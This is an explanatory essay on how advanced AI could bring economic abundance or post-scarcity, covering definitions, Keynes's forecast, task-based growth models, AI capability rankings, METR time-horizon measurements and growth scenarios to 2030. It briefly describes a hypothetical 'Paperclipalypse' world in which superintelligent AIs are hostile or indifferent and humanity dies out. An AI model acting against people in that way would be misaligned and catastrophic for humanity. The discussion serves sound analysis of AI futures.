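# How far advanced AI could bring post-scarcity abundance, and what the capability levels before it would bring

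## What post-scarcity means and how progress towards it is measured

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical state of the economy in which everyone can have the goods and services they need, and most of those they want, with little or no human labour, though some things may still be scarce. Karl Marx, in notebooks of the 1850s, imagined machinery cutting necessary work to a minimum, and the best-known depictions of post-scarcity are in *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now made the idea a subject of economic debate. The heads of the leading AI companies have for years described a path on which AI learns to write software, then to do anything a person can do at a computer, then to design robots that can do the remaining work. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, described the same path in an interview published by McDowell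 (2026) and thought the world was more or less on it so far. "Abundance" is a looser term for output much greater and cheaper than today's. It is a matter of degree, with post-scarcity at the far end.

### Three meanings, tried on a house

Post-scarcity can mean that every good is free, that everyone has what they need, or that production no longer requires human labour. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a country could house everyone while still charging rent and relying on human builders.

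Economists call a good free when anyone can have as much of it as they like without anybody giving up anything else. Seawater at the beach nearly qualifies, but a house does not, because it takes up materials, energy and above all land, and two families cannot both have the same plot near the station. Cheaper construction lowers the cost of a house without removing that conflict, so no technology would make housing free in this sense. A good's price doesn't reliably show whether it is free in this sense either. A government can give away flats that cost a great deal to build. Conversely, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger, in *Scarcity*, a chapter of *The World After Capital*, imagines a company that owns the atmosphere and charges everyone who breathes. Air would then have a price, even though there would be as much of it as before.

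Wenger therefore defines a thing as scarce when there is less of it than people require to meet their needs, which include water but not champagne. By this standard, housing stops being scarce once there is enough sound, dry and warm dwelling space for everybody, whatever it costs to build. He calls that stage sufficiency and places it well short of abundance. On his blog, Continuations, he describes abundance as meeting people's wants as well as their needs, a far larger and perhaps unlimited set, so his use of the word is stricter than the everyday one. He argues that the planet has enough land for everyone's needs, but that homes and food are not abundant because building and growing them on that land still takes a lot of physical resources. Digital information is closer to abundance, since another copy costs nothing. In another post, *World After Capital Getting Past Capital*, he argues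 that the world already has enough physical capital, such as buildings and machines, to meet everyone's basic needs.

That claim is compatible with people sleeping on the streets of rich cities, because sufficiency describes what a society could do with what it has. A society can have enough dwelling space in total and still leave some people without homes. The line between needs and wants is also unclear. In *Needs*, another chapter of the book, Wenger concedes that agreeing on a list of needs is not simple, and he offers his own as a step towards agreement. Whether each child needs a separate bedroom, for example, depends a good deal on the country and the decade.

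The definition of post-scarcity needs to include both abundance for everyone and production without human labour, because either can exist without the other. If machines did all the work of building and maintaining homes, a family without wages or savings might still be unable to rent one from whoever owned the machines and the land. A country could also house everyone decently with today's building trades, but this would still take the labour of millions of people. For housing, post-scarcity would mean a good home for everyone, and for most people roughly the home they would like, with machines doing the building and upkeep. Not everyone could have the best view in the city, because that is a positional good, one whose value lies in its rank or its fixed supply. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* makes the general point that scarcity remains under material abundance, but the kind that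 matters changes.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living. But Keynes thought people might satisfy their absolute needs sooner than they supposed, and would then rather devote their energies to non-economic ends.

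Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high, and that the economic problem (the struggle for subsistence) would be solved or within sight of solution. He assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He also predicted "technological unemployment", as inventors found ways to save labour faster than employers found new uses for it, but he expected this to be temporary.

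Keynes's hundred years end in 2030. Neither of his assumptions held, but his income forecast was a good one for the United States. A fourfold to eightfold rise in a century takes growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, and American income per person has grown at about 2 percent. The fifteen-hour week has not come. In the interview that McDowell published, Jones says Keynes had the direction right but the timing wrong. Hours of work have fallen in virtually every country over the past fifty years, but much more slowly than Keynes expected, and college-educated Americans work longer than they did forty years ago. Jones's explanation is that new jobs appeared in which people were so productive that it was worth having them work. Keynes's own distinction suggests that people also spent part of the extra income on relative needs, which growth cannot satisfy. Both explanations are probably true. Either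 way, a country can become about as rich as Keynes hoped and still depend on full-time work.

### Growth, and what GDP leaves out

Economists usually measure how rich a country has become by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything it produces for final use in a year. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, a rough average income, which economists adjust for inflation before comparing years. Productivity is output per hour of work. A roofer who lays twice as many tiles in an hour has doubled his productivity, even if he works fewer hours and covers no more roofs than before.

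Growth compounds, because each year's increase comes on top of all the earlier ones. Small differences in the yearly rate therefore become very large ones over a working life:

| Growth per year | Time for income to double | Income after 25 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 33 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 700 |

Economic growth of about 30 percent a year or more is called explosive growth. No country is known to have sustained anything close to that for decades. US income per person has stayed close to a line rising 2 percent a year since 1870, writes Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) on his blog, Conversable Economist. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet each changed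 daily life a great deal, but none visibly changed that growth rate. Steam power and electricity also took decades to show up in official statistics, according to the Gulf Times' *Measuring AI's Economic Impact*.

Some of the benefits people hope for from AI would hardly appear in GDP. GDP is a sum of sales, so a good that people stop paying for drops out of it, however much they use it. GDP also leaves out leisure. If AI let a country produce the same output in half the hours, productivity would double and GDP would not change, although most people would consider themselves much better off. Health enters GDP mainly as spending on treatment, and a cheap cure could lower that spending while adding years to people's lives. Taylor thinks such gains could matter more for human well-being than anything AI does for growth, and mentions that people now alive might gain several more decades of healthy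 life.

AI's growth is hard to see in GDP and productivity figures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the price of an AI answer of a given quality fell about sixteenfold a year, and they estimate that the volume of AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than twentyfold a year. Yet GDP growth stayed moderate and productivity barely moved. Much of this gap comes from how GDP is calculated. Firms buy most AI output to make other products, and GDP counts only the final product. Also, when prices fall almost as fast as volume rises, sales grow far more slowly than volume. Official statistics have missed new goods before. American statisticians were slow to add mobile phones to the telephone price index, so it overstated price rises by about 2.3 percentage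 points a year.

To reach the twentyfold figure, however, Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey had to assume that companies divide their computing about equally between developing models and running them, and they used scores on standard tests as a stand-in for economic value. Taylor objects in *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Twenty times the output could therefore bring far less than twenty times the benefit, so the figure is best read as a measure of supply.

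GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise while some people lose their homes. It is a poor measure of post-scarcity, though a fair one of abundance. Measuring post-scarcity would also require knowing at least how many hours people have to work and how many people go without a home, enough food or a doctor.

### Production as a set of tasks

Jones points out that a phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a 1970s chip, yet he is perhaps twice as productive as he would be without it. Economists explain how one input can improve so much and total output so little by describing production as a set of tasks. Building a house, for example, includes tasks such as surveying, drawing plans, laying foundations, wiring and inspection. The builder uses people or machines for each task, whichever are cheaper, and automation moves a task from people to machines. The gain comes from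 replacing workers, who improve slowly, with machines that improve fast. Jobs are also bundles of tasks, so software that reads X-rays takes over one part of a radiologist's work and leaves the rest.

How much total output grows depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage by which producers shift their mix towards a task when it becomes one percent cheaper relative to another. When σ is zero, they do not shift, because the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. A house needs one roof and one set of foundations, so a spare roof is no help to a builder without foundations. When σ is above 1, cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, and enough of the cheap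 ones could raise output without limit.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is 0.5 and the price of architects' drawings halves, builders will use about 40 percent more drawing relative to everything else, but their relative spending on it will fall by about 30 percent. As some tasks become cheaper, the others come to dominate total spending. Jones and Tonetti, who set the elasticity below 1 in their model of the American economy, point out that even an infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. A weak link is a task that production cannot do without and that improves slowly. In slides for Stanford GSB (2026), Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP. Infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out uses for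 free software that nobody has found yet, but it would have to be wrong by a very wide margin to change the conclusion.

Nobody has measured σ for an economy full of capable AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth instead draw on estimates of how easily machines in general have replaced workers, and set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. The paper's baseline is 0.61, taken from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and its range is 0 to 0.83. All of these values are below 1, so optimists and sceptics disagree less about whether weak links exist than about how many tasks machines will take over, and how soon.

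How far an economy could move towards post-scarcity, and at what danger, depends on the level of AI. AI that does part of the work people do at computers, AI that does all of it, and AI that together with robots does every kind of work would leave very different sets of weak links, the tasks that still limit output. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because machines must take over nearly every link in the chain to produce large gains, while breaking a single link may be enough to cause great harm. For example, an AI that wrote software better than any person could help someone attack the financial system years before robots could build a house.

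## The capability levels between today's AI and superintelligence

The usual term for advanced AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is too coarse to show which tasks would still limit output. It means roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, and people disagree about whether those include physical ones. An AI that draws up plans as well as an architect may be no use for laying bricks. Four levels keep such abilities apart:

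| Level | What AI can do | What it cannot do | A sign that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cognitive automation | Some mental work, as well as people and more cheaply | The rest of the mental work, and most physical work | Firms give AI work they used to give to staff, but still need staff to set the tasks and check the results |
| Full cognitive automation | Everything a person could do at a computer, more cheaply | Match people at physical work, because robots lag behind | Employers stop hiring for jobs done wholly at a computer, unless customers or the law insist on a person |
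| Full automation | Together with robots, every task people do, more cheaply | Produce goods without land, materials and energy | Machines build a house and keep it in repair, with nobody on site, for less than a human crew would charge |
| Superintelligence | Nearly every mental task, far better than the best people and than large organisations | Break physical laws, or make every experiment run faster | In field after field, AI solves problems that had defeated thousands of specialists for years |

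The intermediate levels are partial and full cognitive automation. The definition of every level except superintelligence includes a cost condition, because an AI that did a bookkeeper's work perfectly but cost ten times her salary would not replace her.

Costs can fall even if AI gains no new abilities. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the best AI hardly improves. They concede that more advanced models may need much more computing, and that companies may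 use much of their new capacity for research. But even if costs fell more slowly, an economy would still move through much of the stage of partial cognitive automation.

The levels are put in this order for convenience, and AI may not reach them in the same order. Superintelligence could come before full automation, because AI may be able to outthink whole research institutes before robots catch up. An AI's abilities are also uneven. The same system may be better than any mathematician at one kind of proof and worse than a competent office manager at deciding what to work on next. Its weakest abilities determine which level it has reached, though news reports are mostly about its strongest.

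### Rankings by ability

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known ranking. It compares an AI with adults who already have the relevant skill, so it would judge an AI's English prose against that of fluent, literate people. An "Emerging" AI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AI does at least as well as half of the skilled adults, an "Expert" AI reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" AI reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AI does better than everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. To qualify for a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI".

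People use the term AGI for systems at very different levels of this ranking. Some researchers had already called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, and Morris and colleagues put those at the lowest level above no AI. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues place such systems three levels higher.

"Competent AGI" falls between partial and full cognitive automation. It requires median skill at most mental tasks, whereas full cognitive automation requires AI to do all the work people do at a computer, and more cheaply. The difference between "most" and "all" matters a great deal if the few missing tasks are weak links. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, even if laws or habits prevent its use, and they do not require physical skills, so their scheme has no equivalent of full automation.

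According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this ranking treats a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. They are right for economic purposes, since growth depends on how many tasks AI can take over. A more practical problem is that no test is good enough to place a system in the ranking with confidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the ranking, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

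Genewein and colleagues define AGI as "Competent AGI". For them, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. This definition of ASI is close to the table's definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new designs, large groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves AI. They do not forecast progress in robotics.

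Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and instead writes of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use all the tools available to a person working remotely. It can work alone for days or weeks, and it runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

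Powerful AI would go beyond full cognitive automation in most respects and come close to superintelligence, but would not require better robots. Amodei expects the speed of the physical world to limit it, since greater intelligence would not make cells in a dish grow faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he repeats the definition to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him, so his greatest hopes and fears are about the same level.

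### Rankings by effect

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) ranks AI by how much it could change society. At each of its three levels, the change is practically irreversible, meaning no motivated group could undo it. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would change human welfare as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

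AI does not need to be highly capable to have large effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their day could already be narrowly transformative if governments and armies used it widely for surveillance or drone swarms. Electricity changed most of life without doing any mental work, so partial cognitive automation could be enough for transformative AI. They expect radically transformative AI to come from systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, which would probably take near-full cognitive automation or beyond. They argue that even this might not require fully human-level intelligence. They also caution that radical change could come without any lesser change beforehand to serve as a warning.

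The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe whole futures in *Five Worlds of AI*. Their essay does not use the four levels, so the middle column is an approximate translation:

| World | Level of AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Partial cognitive automation, with little further progress | AI helps with some jobs, but people remain better value for most; it disappoints, as nuclear power did |
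| Futurama | Advanced partial cognitive automation, perhaps more; AI remains a tool | A change as large as the industrial revolution and good on the whole, with less poverty and better access to food and healthcare |
| AI-Dystopia | Much the same as in Futurama | An equally large change for the worse, with mass job losses, a tiny rich elite and far more surveillance |
| Singularia | Superintelligence that no longer needs people's data, hardware or energy | AIs treat people kindly and give them unlimited abundance |
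| Paperclipalypse | Much the same as in Singularia | AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out |

Aaronson and Barak say that Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions. Capability alone therefore does not decide whether the outcome is good. The same software could make medical advice almost free or help a government watch everyone, and the same savings in labour could go to the whole population or to a few owners. AI-Dystopia also removes an old protection against tyranny, people's ability to refuse orders. To keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak would use antitrust and open-science rules to stop a few companies or governments from gathering all the power. They add that people might disagree about whether a given future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia, as they now disagree about whether modern capitalism has been a success.

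Singularia and Paperclipalypse are a similar pair, except that they differ in how the AIs treat people. One commenter on the essay suggested that people who worry about AI so often talk past each other because some are trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while others are trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse.

Readers also objected that the five worlds sort outcomes rather than their causes. Two histories that differ in one decision by one person could end in different worlds, so the list gives little help to anyone deciding what to do. This seems right as a criticism of the list as a guide to action. The essay models its worlds on five that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, each of which corresponded to a precise mathematical conjecture and excluded the others. Aaronson and Barak say that theirs are instead extreme cases, and that humanity could end up in a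 mixture of them or move from one to another. The objection also supports their point about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, because if one decision can separate a good world from a bad one, the level of AI cannot determine which of them people get.

### Where AI stood in November 2026

AI had not reached full automation by late 2026, because robots were still far too limited. Industrial robots weld car bodies and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but these machines do a narrow range of work in places arranged or mapped for them. No robot on sale can do everything a plumber does in a house it has never seen. Morris and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind its mental ones. They discuss a test by the AI critic Gary Marcus, in which an AI must work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Passing it would show that the gap was closing, but recent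 advances in mathematics and programming are not evidence that robots are close to doing so.

Even so, AI is now well beyond nearly all people in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. Other runs produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI also helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In programming, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Some of the claimed results are only candidates, such as refutations of a well-known conjecture about how long hard problems must take to solve, and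 the most impressive runs were expensive.

The most widely used measure of progress across tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a research group in Berkeley. METR times people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the next step is to fit a curve for the AI's chance of success against the logarithm of the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent. If h is the horizon and t the time a person needs, the curve has the form

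chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of 12 hours therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours, since it may finish much sooner.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But the measure was least reliable at the top of the scale, where it mattered most. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limit of an AI's ability, a test needs enough tasks the AI can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just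 five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor can also take different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can double at a steady rate even while AI's rate of improvement changes greatly.

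The tasks also leave out much of what makes office work hard. A computer scores them, none involves dealing with colleagues or competitors, and few penalize mistakes, as METR acknowledges. Witkin argues correctly in *Against the METR graph* that a longer horizon on such tasks does not show that AI can do the rest of a programmer's job. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers, since a good deal of paid programming consists of well-defined tasks with checkable results.

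METR has since tried to test some of that other work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason for these weaknesses is that developers improve models by rewarding them for right answers. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but badly for choices such as which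 research question to pursue.

Evidence from inside the AI companies is harder to interpret. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google and finds that AI there manages much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI at OpenAI completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

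METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered casually and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warns that the twofold estimate may overstate the real improvement because it is based on tasks that are easy to check.

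Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The study also covers three internal models that Rodriguez says are better than any the public has seen. Tests of public models therefore give only a lower bound on what AI can do.

Naam and METR could both be right, because AI can progress quickly on checkable tasks and slowly on ordinary work, where goals change and colleagues disagree about whether a job is finished. Neither finding shows that AI has reached full cognitive automation. Even at Anthropic, people still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks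 AGI may still need one or two big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, as Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* reports. The AI of late 2026 is therefore best described as advanced but very uneven partial cognitive automation. It can do in days some work that would take a team of programmers months, but it still needs people to decide which work is worth doing and whether the result is any good.

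## Automating part of the work: how the remaining tasks limit output

While people still do some of the work, how much richer AI can make an economy depends mainly on the automated tasks' share of all costs and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. With both numbers, one can quickly calculate the gain even in the extreme case where AI does its tasks for free.

### When some tasks become free

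To combine tasks into total output, economists use the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (α₁x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task, and the α's measure how much each task matters. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/x₁ + α₂/x₂ + …

The terms now add up like the times for the stages of a journey. Suppose an hour-long commute consists of 24 minutes on a train and 36 on foot. Even if the train became instantaneous, the commute would still take 36 minutes, so a person could make at most 1.67 trips in the time that one used to take.

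The general case works in the same way. In a competitive economy, each task's fraction of the sum in brackets equals its share of total costs. Suppose that tasks with a cost share of s become free, so that producers use them without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero. The other terms, which made up a fraction 1−s of the old sum, remain. Output therefore rises by the factor

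(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive this result on the assumption that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the free tasks add nothing to the others. If those people all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as anyone else, each of these tasks would get 1/(1−s) times as much labour. In an economy where labour is the only input, output would then rise by the factor

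(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table shows total output as a multiple of today's:

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 40 percent (all mental work) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 95 percent | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

The 40 percent for mental work is a round figure for illustration. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 62 percent for the share of American workers with mainly mental jobs and 60 percent for the share of national income that goes to workers, which together imply 37 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume a third.

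Output would probably start near the lower figure for each σ and rise towards the higher one over many years, since people need time to retrain, for example from lawyer to electrician. It might never reach the higher figure, because office blocks and land would be harder to shift to other uses than workers would be. Neither calculation includes new inventions or the extra machines that a richer economy would build, which could raise output further.

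At σ = 0.5, full cognitive automation would bring a good deal of abundance but nothing close to post-scarcity. It would raise income to 1.7 to 2.8 times today's level, which the United States would reach anyway in about 26 to 52 years if it kept growing at 2 percent. Even the higher figure falls short of the fourfold rise at the low end of Keynes's forecast. If the whole gain arrived over ten years, it would add roughly 5 to 11 percentage points to annual growth. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but well below explosive growth, and the boost would end after the ten years because a task can become free only once.

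Automating only part of mental work would raise output less. If AI made a quarter of mental work free, eliminating 10 percent of total costs, output would rise by 11 to 23 percent.

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Suppose workers don't move to the remaining tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Output then doubles when the tasks that make up the first half of all costs become free, and it also doubles when that share rises from 90 to 95 percent. This is why Jones thinks machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much.

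### How much depends on σ

A different σ can change these answers a great deal. For mental work worth a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti calculate a gain of only 18 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. The gain rises to 50 percent at 0.5 and almost 240 percent at 0.75, and it has no limit at 1.

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, studies of how easily machines replace workers almost always find an elasticity below 1, and one review found an average of 0.3. In their model, this elasticity is higher than σ because firms can also respond to a price change by switching whole tasks from people to machines, so σ should be lower still. Second, computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If cheap computing could easily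 have replaced other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

So far, however, spending on AI computing has risen, about sixfold in two years by Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, even as AI answers became much cheaper. This can mean that σ is above 1, but it can also mean that a new product is still reaching its first customers, or that companies are building data centres for demand they expect later. Two years of a boom are too little evidence to tell which. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. A σ somewhat below 1 still looks most likely for the economy as a whole, because drawings of a house cannot substitute for the work of building it.

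### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti apply the task model to American data for 1950 to 2023 to find out what automation has contributed. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Switching to a machine brings no immediate gain, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while a person would have stayed much the same. For example, Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was.

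No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They combined the estimates with data on output, wages and profits, and concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

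They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the same speed but only at the tasks they already did. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more machines do not explain, actually grew by 1.2 percent a year. In this scenario, that growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that almost all spending went to the tasks people still did, where productivity grew slowly.

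The exact percentage depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it is 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950. ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. If automation went only half as fast as they suggest, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are. Until then, their history is good evidence that growth depended on spreading machines to new tasks, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

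They have also revised their numbers. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February conversation with them, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The figures above come from the 29 March draft, which warns that they may change again.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the future, with the added assumption that automation also speeds up research. In the slower simulation, AI continues the pattern of earlier automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

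The faster simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and nears 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model, which has no limits on land or energy, no longer describes a real economy. The simulation also begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it does not describe the economy of 2026 either, though actual growth could still catch up with it later.

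Jones showed higher numbers in his May 2026 slides, with growth reaching 13 percent on the faster path. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that figure to 2040.

Each simulation has two versions, one where machines eventually take over every task and one where 3 percent of tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks remain forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. The two versions show no visible difference for 75 years in the slower simulation, but in the faster one they diverge within the lifetime of most people now living, and the boom continues only if machines take over every task.

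The slower simulation is less settled than its gentle curve suggests. Its long-run growth rate is

Φn/(1−Φ),

where n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 percent, and Φ measures how strongly each gain in output leads to further gains. Their estimate of Φ is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent. If it were above 1, growth would never settle down at all. Small errors in the historical estimates could therefore completely change the distant future, while making much less difference to the next few decades.

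### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also worked with Korinek and colleagues on a model with a much shorter horizon, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. It divides American workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff do cognitive work that AI can affect. Everyone else, including builders and cooks, does work that AI does not affect until 2030 in the model. The model sets σ at 0.5, and its three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

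| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of people's present work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
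| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
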